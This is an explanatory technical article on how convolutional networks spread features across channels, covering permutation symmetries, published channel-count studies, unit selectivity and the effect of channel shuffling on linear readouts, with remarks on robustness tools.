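# Sparse and distributed encoding of features across the channels of convolutional networks, and what it means for robustness tools

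## Channels, features and three ways to reorder a layer

A convolutional neural network recognises images by passing them through a series of layers. Each layer outputs a stack of two-dimensional maps, called channels, and later layers can use only the information in those channels. A feature is a property of the image that the channel values encode, such as "wheel", "red" or "object on the left". Some features are encoded almost entirely in one channel, while others can be read only by combining dozens or hundreds of channels.

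The difference matters for diagnosing why a trained vision model fails, because many diagnostic tools work on channels one at a time. For example, an engineer looks at the images that activate channel 212, decides that it responds to wheels, and turns it down or switches it off if it seems to cause mistakes. Such a tool will presumably miss features that no single channel carries by itself. But how many channels carry a feature depends on how "carry" is defined, and the literature uses "sparse", "order" and "permutation" in several senses.

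### One image through four channels

Each channel is the output of its own filter, a small block of weights that slides across the input. Some papers call the channel itself a filter or a unit. The filter has one slice for every input channel. At each position, the layer multiplies each weight by the input value beneath it and adds up the products across all slices. In an example from *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, there are two input channels. One slice contributes 37 and the other 19, so the output at that position is 56. Most networks then apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

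Take an invented layer with four channels, each only two positions high and two wide, and a photograph of a car:

| Channel | Map (top row / bottom row) | Mean | Weight for "car" | Weight for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 / 8, 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 2, 2 / 0, 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0 / 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1, 3 / 2, 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The means come from global average pooling, which replaces each channel's map by its average, so that the whole layer shrinks to one number per channel, here (3, 1, 0, 2). Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, proposed the operation as a substitute for the large fully connected layers that then sat at the end of image classifiers. After pooling comes the readout, the weights that turn channel values into a prediction, usually a single linear layer. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative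 Localization*, write the score of class $c$ as

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k,$$

where $F_k$ is the pooled value of channel $k$ and $w_k^c$ is the weight of that channel for the class. (Their formula sums each map where the table averages it, which only rescales the weights.) The car score is 6 − 1 + 0 + 1 = 6 and the cat score is −3 + 1 + 0 + 1 = −1, so the network answers "car".

Nothing in the formula ties a class to a channel. Lin and colleagues deliberately built in such a tie. Their last layer produced exactly one map per category, and the mean of each map went straight into the softmax, the function that converts scores into probabilities. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement as an encoder, then pooling, then a linear layer. In that arrangement, training may use one channel for a class or all of them. The textbook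 chapter cautions against expecting one channel per class, because training makes channels jointly useful. An edge detector may therefore be a direction in channel space, meaning a weighted combination of channels treated as one feature. The column of car weights above is one such direction.

### Sparse and distributed encoding

One can put a number on how widely a layer spreads a feature. Let $P(S)$ be the performance of a readout that sees only the channels in a set $S$, and fix a share $\tau$ of full performance, say 90%. Then

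$$k_\tau = \min\{\,|S| : P(S) \ge \tau\, P(\text{all channels})\,\}$$

is the smallest number of channels that reaches this share. An encoding is sparse when $k$ is one or a few, and distributed when $k$ is large. These are the ends of a scale, and no natural boundary divides it.

The number also depends on choices that have little to do with the network. Suppose a readout of all channels answers a balanced yes/no question with 95% accuracy. If the threshold is 90% of that accuracy, it is 85.5%, but if it is 90% of the 45 points above chance, it is 90.5%. The best set of channels is also hard to find. A layer of 512 channels contains about 2.8 billion sets of four, and nobody trains a readout on each, so a reported $k$ is generally an upper bound.

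Sparse encoding is different from activation sparsity, which is the share of channels that are zero for a given image. If a layer has a hundred channels and each responds to a different breed of dog, a photograph of a dog turns on exactly one, so activation sparsity is 99%. "Poodle" can be read from a single channel, but reading "dog" requires most of the hundred. Conversely, a layer in which no channel is ever zero can still encode brightness sparsely, with one channel that tracks it perfectly.

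Measurements of activation sparsity therefore do not determine $k$, even when many activations are zero. *Compressing DMA Engine* (2017) reports that on average 62% of activations were zero over the whole training of several networks of that period, including AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet. The measured sparsity also depends on what is counted. *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) counts exact zeros after the ReLU at every position of every map. By that count the four-channel layer is 50% sparse (eight zeros among sixteen values), although only one channel in four is silent. *The Impact of Activation Sparsity on Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) points out that much of the literature uses "sparsity" to mean zero-valued weights instead. In *The Power of Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, for instance, Changpinyo, Sandler and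 Zhmoginov (2017) use it to mean missing connections between channels.

A polysemantic channel responds to several unrelated features. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Polysemanticity is about how many features one channel holds, while $k$ is about how many channels one feature needs. A feature can need few channels even if those channels are polysemantic. If channel A fires for cats and cars, and channel B for cars and boats, then A minus B picks out cats and A plus B picks out cars, so two channels suffice for either. A feature can also be distributed across channels that each have one clean meaning, as "dog" is in the layer of dog breeds. The first case occurs in real networks, at least in language models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*,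 a post on the Alignment Forum, cites work on the Pythia language models in which small combinations of polysemantic neurons recovered concepts cleanly.

### A compensated permutation changes nothing

Now put the channels of the example in the order 3, 4, 1, 2. The pooled values become (0, 2, 3, 1). If one reorders the readout weights in the same way, the car weights become (1, 0.5, 2, −1) and the score is 0 + 1 + 6 − 1 = 6, as before. The same trick works between two hidden layers. *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) states it for a fully connected network with weight matrices $\mathbf{W}^l$ and biases $\mathbf{b}^l$: for any permutation matrices $\mathbf{P}^l$ of the hidden layers, the weights

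$$\tilde{\mathbf{W}}^l = \mathbf{P}^l\,\mathbf{W}^l\,(\mathbf{P}^{l-1})^\top, \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{b}}^l = \mathbf{P}^l\,\mathbf{b}^l$$

compute the same function, with the input and output left in their old order. The matrix on the left reorders what the layer produces, and the one on the right undoes the reordering of what it receives.

Changpinyo and colleagues prove the counterpart for convolutional networks. Their lemma covers a dense network with distinct weights and biases whose nonlinearities act on each channel separately. A ReLU gives the same result whether one reorders the channels before it or after it, so each reordering passes through the nonlinearity and cancels against its inverse in the next convolution. Layer $i$, with $n_i$ channels, has $n_i!$ possible orders, and one can choose the order of each layer independently. A network with hidden layers of widths $n_1, \dots,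 n_L$ therefore has at least

$$n_1! \times n_2! \times \cdots \times n_L!$$

distinct versions that give the same output for every input. For one layer of four channels that makes 24. For one layer of 256 channels it is a number with 507 digits.

A layer that normalises each channel by its neighbours in the list would violate the conditions. Residual connections add the channels of an earlier layer to those of a later one, so both layers must take the same order, which reduces the count.

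The words "at least" are needed because permutation is not the only change that preserves the function. With ReLUs, one can also multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number (*Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights*, 2025). Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer and show that a broad class of such symmetries acts on the hidden activations by adding, duplicating and scaling features. Duplication matters to anyone who edits channels because it changes the effect of removing one. If channel 1 of the example is replaced by two copies, each with value 3 and car weight 1, the score is still 6, and either copy alone is as readable as the original, so $k$ has not changed. But switching off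 one copy lowers the score by 3, whereas switching off the original lowered it by 6. A tool that ranks channels by the damage their removal does would therefore halve its estimate, although the network computes the same function.

### A fixed permutation breaks a trained network, but training can learn it

If we reorder the channels but keep the old readout, its weights multiply the values (0, 2, 3, 1). The car score falls to 1.5, the cat score rises to 8.5, and the network predicts "cat". Reordering loses no information, so a new readout trained on the reordered values can recover the old scores exactly by learning the old weights in their new positions.

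In *Access Control of Semantic Segmentation Models Using Encrypted Feature Maps*, Ito, MaungMaung and colleagues (2022) used channel reordering to make a model work properly only with a secret key. They trained networks that label every pixel of an image, and during training they reordered the channels of one layer according to the key. They measured performance by mean IoU, the average overlap between predicted and true regions, where 100 is perfect. With the key applied near the output, the segmentation network DeepLabv3 scored 65.15, against 65.77 for an unprotected model. Without the reordering, the protected model scored 3.49, and in the examples they show it labelled everything as background. These scores are averages over ten runs with different keys and starting weights, so a lucky key does not explain them.

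Learning the permuted order lowered the score at some positions. At the worst of the six, the score with the correct key was only 38.72. Ito and colleagues attribute this to residual connections on both sides of that layer, which keep a neighbouring convolution from cancelling the permutation. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, since the position nearest the input, which they say has no such connections, still reached only 54.79. The backbone (the part of the network that extracts features) had already been trained on ImageNet, and a permutation inside it disrupts weights that fitted the old order. Thirty epochs of further training may not have been enough to repair them.

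### A fresh shuffle removes channel identity

A fresh shuffle puts the channels in a new random order at each forward pass. *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information* (Fan, Xian and colleagues, 2020) applied one before the later convolutions of its networks, independently at every training and test step. In residual networks, the skip branch was shuffled too, so that the model could not learn to bypass the shuffle. Islam and colleagues placed their random shuffle between the pooling and the linear layer. The order must keep changing for the test to be informative, because a linear layer trained on one fixed order would learn it. Under a fresh shuffle, no weight is tied to a particular channel, so the readout can rely only on quantities that don't depend on channel order, such as the total.

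Both papers describe what they destroy as order. Islam and colleagues write that networks encode position through the "ordering of the channel dimensions", and Fan and colleagues refer to the "ordering of feature maps". They mean the fixed identity of each channel, so that channel 1 is the same channel from one image to the next. The literal order does not matter, because a compensated permutation can put the channels in any order without changing a prediction. An ordinary filter looks at neighbouring pixels together, but it sums over all the channels, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Channels are like the columns of a spreadsheet, which can be rearranged freely as long as their headers move with them. A fresh shuffle is like removing the headers.

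A feature's $k$ does not determine whether it survives this treatment. A feature in one channel may be lost because that channel can no longer be identified at the readout, while a feature spread over the whole layer may survive if it changes the total across channels.

Permutation importance, a standard way of ranking a model's inputs, swaps the values of one channel between images but leaves every channel in its place. If the car photograph receives its channel 1 value from another image in which that channel is inactive, its pooled values become (0, 1, 0, 2), the car score drops to 0 and the cat score rises to 2. When the swap is repeated over many images, the loss of accuracy measures how much the model relies on channel 1. Each readout weight still applies to the same channel, but the value in channel 1 no longer comes from the image being classified.

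### What robustness tools do

A robustness tool finds, explains or repairs a trained model's failures on changed, rare or hostile inputs. A foggy road-camera image is a changed input, and a photo of a cow on a beach is a rare one. Hostile inputs include images that an attacker has altered slightly to force an error, and images containing a backdoor trigger, which is a pattern that makes a tampered model give the attacker's chosen answer. Some tools search the activations for features that misclassified images share. Others name channels or directions so that a person can judge whether the model relies on the right features. A third group suppresses, prunes or retrains the parts of the model identified as the cause of the failures.

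Channels are convenient to work with because they are already part of the network and don't have to be fitted. But a channel number is meaningful only within one trained model. Nothing ties the wheel detector to channel 212 when the network is retrained from a different random start, so a list of bad channels does not carry over to a retrained copy, and comparing two models channel by channel requires matching their channels first. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) builds a backdoor defence on this symmetry, the fact that a network's units can be reordered without changing the function it computes.

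## How many channels each feature needs

To estimate how many channels a feature needs without testing every set of channels, researchers usually rank the channels and test only the top ones. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, did this for the twenty object classes of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs with a box drawn around each object. Their network was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the counts below come from the 256 channels of its last convolutional layer, conv-5.

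### Object classes in AlexNet

Agrawal and colleagues reduced each channel's 6 × 6 map to its maximum, so each boxed object became a list of 256 numbers. For each class, they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) to separate objects of that class, such as cats, from everything else. They ranked the channels by the absolute size of their weights, then trained a new SVM on the top channel alone, another on the top two, and so on through seventeen sizes up to all 256. They scored each SVM by average precision, which is high when nearly all objects of the class rank above nearly all others.

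The table gives the number of channels needed to reach 50% and 90% of the full layer's score for eight of the twenty classes. "Fine-tuned" means that the network was trained further on PASCAL after its original ImageNet training.

| Class | 50%, ImageNet only | 90%, ImageNet only | 50%, fine-tuned | 90%, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 | 1 | 10 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 30 | 2 | 25 |
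| Bicycle | 3 | 35 | 1 | 30 |
| Motorbike | 3 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 | 10 | 50 |

Across all twenty classes, the network trained only on ImageNet needs a median of 10 channels to reach half the score and 40 to reach 90% of it. Every class needs many more channels to get from half to 90%. Cats need two channels for half the score and twenty for 90%, so the code for "cat" is sparse or moderately distributed depending on the threshold. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that most of the code is distributed, and that only a few classes have anything like a "grandmother cell", the neuroscientists' name for a neuron that responds to one specific thing, such as one's grandmother. They define a grandmother cell for cats as a channel that fires on all cats and nothing else. They found channels that roughly fit this definition for bicycles,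 people, cars and cats.

The exact numbers deserve some caution. No readout used between 50 and 80 channels, so the true number for birds, listed as 80, could be as low as 51. Fine-tuning lowers most of the counts but raises the motorbike's from 3 to 10, which suggests that a difference of a few channels means little. The single channel for "person" is less impressive than it looks, because people are by far the most common objects in this dataset. A random ranking has an average precision equal to the share of objects that belong to the class, so even a useless channel gets part of the way to half of the full score for people, but very little of the way for sofas.

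Agrawal and colleagues also compared the 50 highest-ranked channels for each class. They report little overlap, with related classes sharing more, and count this as further evidence of a distributed code, since different classes use different subsets. But two random lists would share 19.5% of their channels on average, and twenty lists of 50 must overlap by at least about 15% on average because there are only 256 channels, so the average overlap cannot be far below chance. Low overlap would also be compatible with a sparse code in which each class had its own few channels, so the evidence for a distributed code comes from the number of channels each class needs.

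Agrawal and colleagues also replaced every activation above zero with 1, which preserves which channels fired and where, but discards how strongly. The network's mean average precision at classifying whole PASCAL images from conv-5 fell from 65.6 to 60.8. In the two fully connected layers that follow, the loss was under half a point. They call the effect negligible, which is fair for the later layers but slightly understates the drop at conv-5. Still, the pattern of active and inactive channels contains most of the information a linear readout needs to name the objects in an image.

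All of these counts concern what an object is. Taking the maximum of each map discards where the channel fired. This lowered the image classification score by only about three points (65.6 to 62.5), but it nearly halved the score for detection (47.6 to 25.4), where the system must also locate the object. A feature such as "object on the left" could need quite a different number of channels.

### Parts, materials and colours

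*Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) extended the channel counts to features other than object classes. It used Broden, a dataset of more than 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. The labels for 682 of these concepts mark individual pixels, so Fong and Vedaldi could test whether a set of channels indicates where a concept is as well as whether it is present.

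For this segmentation task they first turned each channel into an on/off signal. Channel $k$ counts as on at a given position if its activation $A_k$ exceeds a threshold $T_k$, set so that the channel is on at only 0.5% of positions over the whole dataset. The predicted mask for an image $\mathbf{x}$ is then

$$M(\mathbf{x};\mathbf{w}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{I}\big(A_k(\mathbf{x}) > T_k\big)\Big),$$

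where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, $w_k$ is a learned weight, and $\sigma$ squashes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. A pixel belongs to the mask if the result exceeds ½, which happens when the sum is positive. Suppose the weights for "wheel" are 2, 1 and −1.5. Where the first and third channels are on, the sum is 0.5 and the pixel counts as wheel. Where only the third is on, it does not. Setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives back a single channel, so the formula covers both cases. The score is the overlap between predicted and true regions.

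To find how many channels a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi learned weights for all the channels, kept the $F$ channels with the largest weights, and learned new weights for those. In AlexNet's conv-5, average segmentation performance peaked at about 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. In classification, which only tests whether the concept appears somewhere in the image, performance for most categories levelled off by 50 channels. It had nearly levelled off at 15 for scenes, but materials needed many more.

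The segmentation figures don't establish either that parts are sparse or that colours are distributed. Performance for parts and materials peaked and then fell as more channels were added. Extra channels cannot remove information, since the readout could always give them zero weight, so the fall is a failure of training. Fong and Vedaldi also attribute it to training, noting that parts are small and that learning became less stable as the number of weights grew. A better-trained readout might have kept improving well past 8 channels.

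The figure of 128 channels for colours is suspect for a different reason. A pixel can enter the mask only if at least one of the selected channels is on there. The threshold leaves each channel on at 0.5% of positions, so on average 8 channels can cover at most 4% of positions, and 128 channels at most 64%. Colours often fill large areas, such as a sky or a wall, so a readout may need many channels to cover all the pixels. The threshold probably accounts for part of the large count, though *Net2Vec* did not test this.

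The comparison with the best single channel is more reliable. Learned combinations matched or beat that channel for 75.7% of concepts in segmentation and 88.1% in classification at conv-5, and for 91.6% and 87.8% at the first convolutional layer. The exceptions again look like failures of training. Of the 133 concepts for which the combination did worse in classification at conv-5, 103 had at most twenty positive training examples, too few to fit 256 weights. In segmentation, the concepts for which it did worse either had few examples or covered less than 1% of the image.

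Combining channels multiplied the score by two to four in networks trained on image labels, and by five or six in versions of AlexNet trained without labels, for instance by tracking objects through video. Fong and Vedaldi take this to mean that networks trained without labels spread these concepts across more channels. The gain could also be larger because the best single channels in those networks were poor.

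### Random subsets do nearly as well

Even when a feature needs a hundred channels, they don't all seem to make separate contributions, and some can probably be lost without damage. The evidence comes from *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, in which Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) picked channels at random instead of ranking them. They worked mainly on the last layer before the classifier, which in a ResNet (a convolutional network with residual connections) holds one pooled number per channel. On each random subset, they trained a linear readout for a new task, such as telling apart breeds of cats and dogs.

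Their measure is the share of channels one can discard at random. For a network $g$ with $|g|$ channels, a task $T$ and a tolerance $\delta$, it can be written as

$$DR(g,T,\delta) = 1 - \frac{f^*}{|g|},$$

where $f^*$ is the smallest subset size at which random subsets reach, on average, a share $\delta$ of the full layer's performance. The average should run over all subsets of that size. Since there are far too many, Nanda and colleagues drew five for each of a few sizes. The scores of the five differed very little, so the result does not depend on a lucky draw.

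The table converts their figures for $\delta = 0.9$ into approximate numbers of channels. All three networks were trained on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small images in 10 and 100 classes, Pets covers 37 breeds, and Flowers covers 102 species.

| Network | Channels in layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Pets | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 102 | 256 | 51 | 256 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 205 | 1,024 | 205 | 1,638 |
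| WideResNet-50-2 | 2,048 | 102 | 410 | 102 | 1,024 |

For CIFAR-10, a random tenth of the channels in ResNet-50's last layer is usually enough. But these counts are for whole tasks. A readout that sorts images into ten classes needs several features, and any one of them could need fewer channels. The channels were also picked at random, so a well-chosen set might be smaller.

This is compatible with a distributed encoding, but not with one in which every channel matters. Suppose each of 100 channels carries the brightness of the image plus its own independent noise, and the noise has four times the variance of the brightness signal. One channel explains 20% of the variation in brightness, any twenty averaged together explain 83%, and all hundred explain 96%. Estimating brightness well takes many channels, but it doesn't matter which ones. Suppose instead that the feature is the sum of 100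 unrelated channels of equal variance. Then every channel matters, because any twenty explain only 20% of the feature's variation and explaining 90% takes ninety. The results for CIFAR-10 and Pets look much more like the first case. ResNet-50 on Flowers, where 90% of the performance takes about 80% of the channels, is closer to the second.

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) found a similar pattern using a different method. The networks included a Wide-ResNet-28, a convolutional classifier with 512 units in its final representation for CIFAR-10 and 1,024 for CIFAR-100. The experiment kept a random group of units, set the rest to zero, and measured the remaining accuracy, with 500 random groups for each size. Above a certain size, a group of $w$ units performed about as well as a separate network with only $w$ units in that layer, and the group's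 error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{w}$. Averaging noisy copies reduces error at the same rate, which fits the brightness example.

Nanda and colleagues traced the redundancy mostly to the layer's width. When they retrained ResNet-50 with ever narrower last layers, the redundancy faded until, with only 8 channels, a readout needed over 90% of them. Dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the rest cannot rely on them, made almost no difference at any strength, although one would expect it to encourage redundancy. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, did increase the redundancy. They also compared random channels with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Once $k$ exceeded about 20% of the layer's width, $k$ random channels performed nearly as well as the top $k$ components, so a random fifth of the channels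 apparently captured most of the variation that any set of that many directions could.

An average accuracy close to the full layer's can hide a large loss on some classes. Nanda and colleagues found that when removing channels lowered accuracy, most of the loss was in a few classes. A readout of 205 channels that keeps 90% of the accuracy on CIFAR-10 may therefore be nearly as accurate as the full layer on most classes but much less accurate on one or two, which are the classes of interest to someone looking for failures on rare inputs.

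### How much a single channel can tell

The claim at the other end of the scale is that some channels are "object detectors" by themselves. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several ways of testing this claim on the same AlexNet units, including units in conv-5 and the fully connected layers after it. They used 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly.

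One common measure, precision, takes the 60 images that activate a unit most and asks what share belong to one class. Earlier work had accepted a unit as a detector if the share exceeded 75%. Another, class-conditional mean activity selectivity, compares the average activation $\mu_A$ for the preferred class with the average $\mu_{\neg A}$ for all other images:

$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}.$$

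Unit 1199 of the first fully connected layer is an excellent detector of monarch butterflies by both measures, with scores of 0.98 and 0.92, but the 60 images that activate it most include only 59 of the 1,241 monarchs in the set. The other monarchs are spread over the whole range of activations, including 72 that do not activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues report that, with the threshold set to best balance hits against false alarms, over 99% of the images above it did not show monarchs.

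That last figure is a harsher measure than it sounds, because only about one image in 580 shows a monarch. A unit that stayed below the threshold for 90% of all other images would still produce about 72,000 false alarms and at most 1,241 hits. The monarch unit carries a good deal of information about monarchs, but it cannot identify them alone. No unit in the sample could do so for its preferred class, and the best ranked just 8% of that class's images above every image of any other class.

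Gale and colleagues also checked three units in the newer networks GoogLeNet and VGG-16 that an earlier method had identified as the best bus detectors. None reached the 75% criterion. The earlier method measures whether a unit's active area overlaps with the buses in an image, so a unit could pass that test and still miss the 75% criterion. Finally, volunteers looked at synthetic images designed to activate a unit as strongly as possible. Only 4.3% of the conv-5 units had images in which at least 80% of the volunteers saw a common object.

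These results seem to contradict the "grandmother cells" for bicycles and cats that Agrawal and colleagues found in AlexNet's conv-5. Much of the conflict arises because their study used twenty broad classes in boxes that contained little besides the object, which are far easier to separate than a thousand narrow classes in whole photographs. A channel may respond well to cats in general even if no channel isolates Siamese cats. Agrawal and colleagues also used a looser standard, judging channels by their precision-recall curves without requiring near-perfect separation.

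The converse question is how many features one channel affects. Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, studied it in the 2,048 units of ResNet-50's last layer before the classifier. They fitted a linear map from these units to the inputs of an image generator, changed one unit at a time, and watched how the generated picture changed. A second program measured nine labelled parts of the picture, such as ears, legs and snout. If $x$ lists the changes in the $n$ measurements, the "label sparsity" of the unit is

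$$s(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|x\|_1 / \|x\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1},$$

where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes and $\|x\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. A unit that changes the size of one part only scores 1, and a unit that changes all nine equally scores 0. With three equal changes and six zeros, the score is (3 − 1.73)/2, or about 0.63.

The researchers tested mostly dog breeds. A few units scored high, for instance by changing almost only the ears or the legs, while most changed several parts together. Some units also changed the predicted breed, but no single unit had much effect on predictions for the border collie. The measurements do not give a $k$ for "ears", because a unit that affects only the ears may be one of many that do. They were also made on generated pictures, and an error in the linear map could make a unit look more or less specific to one part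 than it is.

In a network with no classes to learn, Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, found that channels fall into two groups. Their network was a UNet, a convolutional network that here learned only to remove noise from ImageNet pictures 64 pixels wide. For each of the 512 channels in its middle block, they took the spatial average on about 50,000 images and computed the participation ratio

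$$\frac{\|c\|_1^2}{n\,\|c\|_2^2},$$

where $c$ lists the channel's averages and $n$ is the number of images. If a channel has the same positive value on 500 of the 50,000 images and is zero on the rest, the ratio is 0.01. If it is equally active on all of them, it is 1. The values formed two clusters. Specialized channels respond to few images, and the pictures that activate them most share a recognisable pattern: dog faces, say, or a bird on a branch, or a regular grid. Common channels respond to most images, and Kadkhodaie and colleagues suggest that they carry general properties such as brightness and the layout of the scene.

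A specialized channel is a good candidate for a sparsely encoded feature, but the participation ratio cannot confirm it. The ratio measures how rarely a channel is active, not how many dog faces fail to activate it, and misses of this kind were the monarch unit's weakness. Kadkhodaie and colleagues did not train a readout on individual channels. A "common" channel does not necessarily encode features in a distributed way either, for the same reason that activation sparsity does not determine $k$.

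### What moves the count

The counts in this section range from 1 channel for half the performance on "person" to about 1,638 channels for 90% of the performance on flowers. Much of that range comes from differences in measurement method.

The number of channels needed depends partly on the difficulty of the task. *From Channel Bias to Feature Redundancy* (2023), a study of classifiers that learn new classes from a few examples, found that different pairs of classes depend on different channels. Ten classes form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so a task with more classes will use more of the layer's channels even if separating each pair takes only a few. But the number of classes doesn't fully explain how many channels a task needs. CIFAR-100 and Flowers have almost the same number of classes, yet ResNet-50 needs 1,024 random channels for one and 1,638 for the other.

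The ranking method also affects the count. An SVM's penalty favors several small weights over one large one, so it would split a weight of 6 into 3 and 3 across two duplicate channels, and both would rank below a channel with a weight of 4. If both still make the list, one is redundant. Unless all channels are on the same scale, a channel with small values also needs a larger weight to make the same contribution. The ranking isn't arbitrary, since in *Net2Vec* a channel's weight correlated significantly with its own segmentation score for 82% of concepts at conv-5. But with as much redundancy as Nanda and colleagues report, the smallest sufficient set could have far fewer channels than the published counts.

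All the readouts here are linear, and a nonlinear one might need fewer channels. Replacing channels with learned directions also leaves the number uncertain. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which re-describe a layer through units that are rarely active. With one type of autoencoder, 13 of 15 image and text concepts did best with several units combined, but when a second type was also available, 12 of the 15 did best with a single unit.

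The per-concept counts also come from AlexNet, whose conv-5 layer is an eighth as wide as the last layer of ResNet-50. A cow takes 100 channels, or 39% of AlexNet's layer, and CIFAR-10 takes 205, or 10% of ResNet-50's. The counts differ by a factor of about two, while the percentages differ by a factor of about four. The similarity in counts may be a coincidence, since the tasks and selection methods differ, but it is a reason not to carry percentages over from one network to another.

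A readout may recover a feature from a channel that the network doesn't use for that feature. Fong and Vedaldi could read colours from AlexNet, but the network learned to name objects, and its later layers may give those channels little weight for distinguishing a cat from a car. Switching channels off tests more directly whether the network uses them, but redundancy complicates that test too. If almost any 205 channels of ResNet-50 suffice for CIFAR-10, deleting the 205 highest-ranked ones leaves 1,843 others from which a new readout could probably recover most of the same information.

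## What information can survive a scrambled channel order

A readout depends on a fixed channel order whether it uses one channel or a hundred, and a fresh shuffle destroys that order. If the shuffle sits between global average pooling and a single linear readout, one can calculate exactly what information survives, and this depends little on how many channels carry a feature.

### What a shuffle does to a trained readout

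Let $z_1, \dots, z_C$ be the pooled values of an image's $C$ channels, and $w_1, \dots, w_C$ the readout weights of one class. A shuffle picks an order $\pi$ at random, with all orders equally likely, and the score becomes $s = \sum_i w_i z_{\pi(i)}$. Each weight is equally likely to meet any of the values, so on average it meets their mean $\bar z$. The expected score and its variance over all orders are

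$$\mathbb{E}[s] = C\,\bar w\,\bar z, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(s) = \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_i (w_i - \bar w)^2 \sum_j (z_j - \bar z)^2.$$

These are old results about randomly paired lists of numbers. *Moments of Magic Squares* (Mathewson, 2026) states them in this form and credits the variance result to Wald and Wolfowitz. *An Introduction to Permutation Processes (version 0.5)* (Han, 2024) proves a more general version that goes back to Hoeffding in 1951. If all the weights are equal, the variance is zero, because each value gets the same weight in any position.

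The car photograph from the four-channel example has pooled values (3, 1, 0, 2). The car weights are (2, −1, 1, 0.5) and the cat weights are (−1, 1, 2, 0.5). These are the same four numbers, so only their order distinguishes the classes. In the original channel order, "car" wins by 6 to −1. Both sets of weights average 0.625, so after a shuffle each class has an expected score of 4 × 0.625 × 1.5 = 3.75, with a standard deviation of about 2.8. Over the 24 possible orders, "car" wins 11 times, "cat" wins 11 times and two orders give a tie.

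### The best readout adds up the channels

A readout trained under the shuffle can do better than this, but only within narrow limits. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right class. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so the loss at an average of several score vectors is never higher than the average of their losses (Jensen's inequality). Let $W$ hold the weights with one row per class, $b$ one constant per class, and $P_\pi z$ the shuffled values. For an image of class $y$,

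$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\ell(W P_\pi z + b,\, y)\big] \;\ge\; \ell\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[W P_\pi z] + b,\, y\big) = \ell(\bar W z + b,\, y),$$

where $\bar W$ replaces every weight in a row by the row's mean. The right-hand side is the loss of a readout with equal weights within each class. Averaging the weights therefore never raises the expected loss on any image, and no readout can beat the best one with equal weights. Its score for class $c$ is

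$$S_c = \bar w_c\, T + b_c, \qquad T = \sum_j z_j,$$

so all it can use is $T$, the total of the channels.

Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, prove the main steps for random transformations in general. They show that a linear model trained on randomly transformed inputs with a strictly convex loss learns weights that the transformations don't change, and that averaging a linear model over all permutations gives every input the same weight. Cross-entropy with several classes isn't quite strictly convex, because adding the same amount to every class's score doesn't change the probabilities. An optimal readout may therefore have unequal weights, as long as every class's row deviates from equal weights in the same way, because those deviations then cancel.

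The class scores are straight lines when plotted against $T$, and the readout picks the class with the highest line. Each line can be highest over at most one interval of $T$. With scores of 0 for cats, $T - 1$ for dogs and $2T - 4$ for cars, the readout picks "cat" when $T$ is below 1, "dog" between 1 and 3, and "car" above 3. If some cats had totals near 1 and others near 3, with the dogs near 2, no such readout could classify them all correctly.

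Without the constants $b_c$, all the lines pass through zero, and the class with the largest mean weight wins for every image whose total is positive. Some normalisation layers subtract the mean over channels from each image's values. If the shuffle and the readout come directly after that subtraction, every total is zero and gives a linear readout no information about the image.

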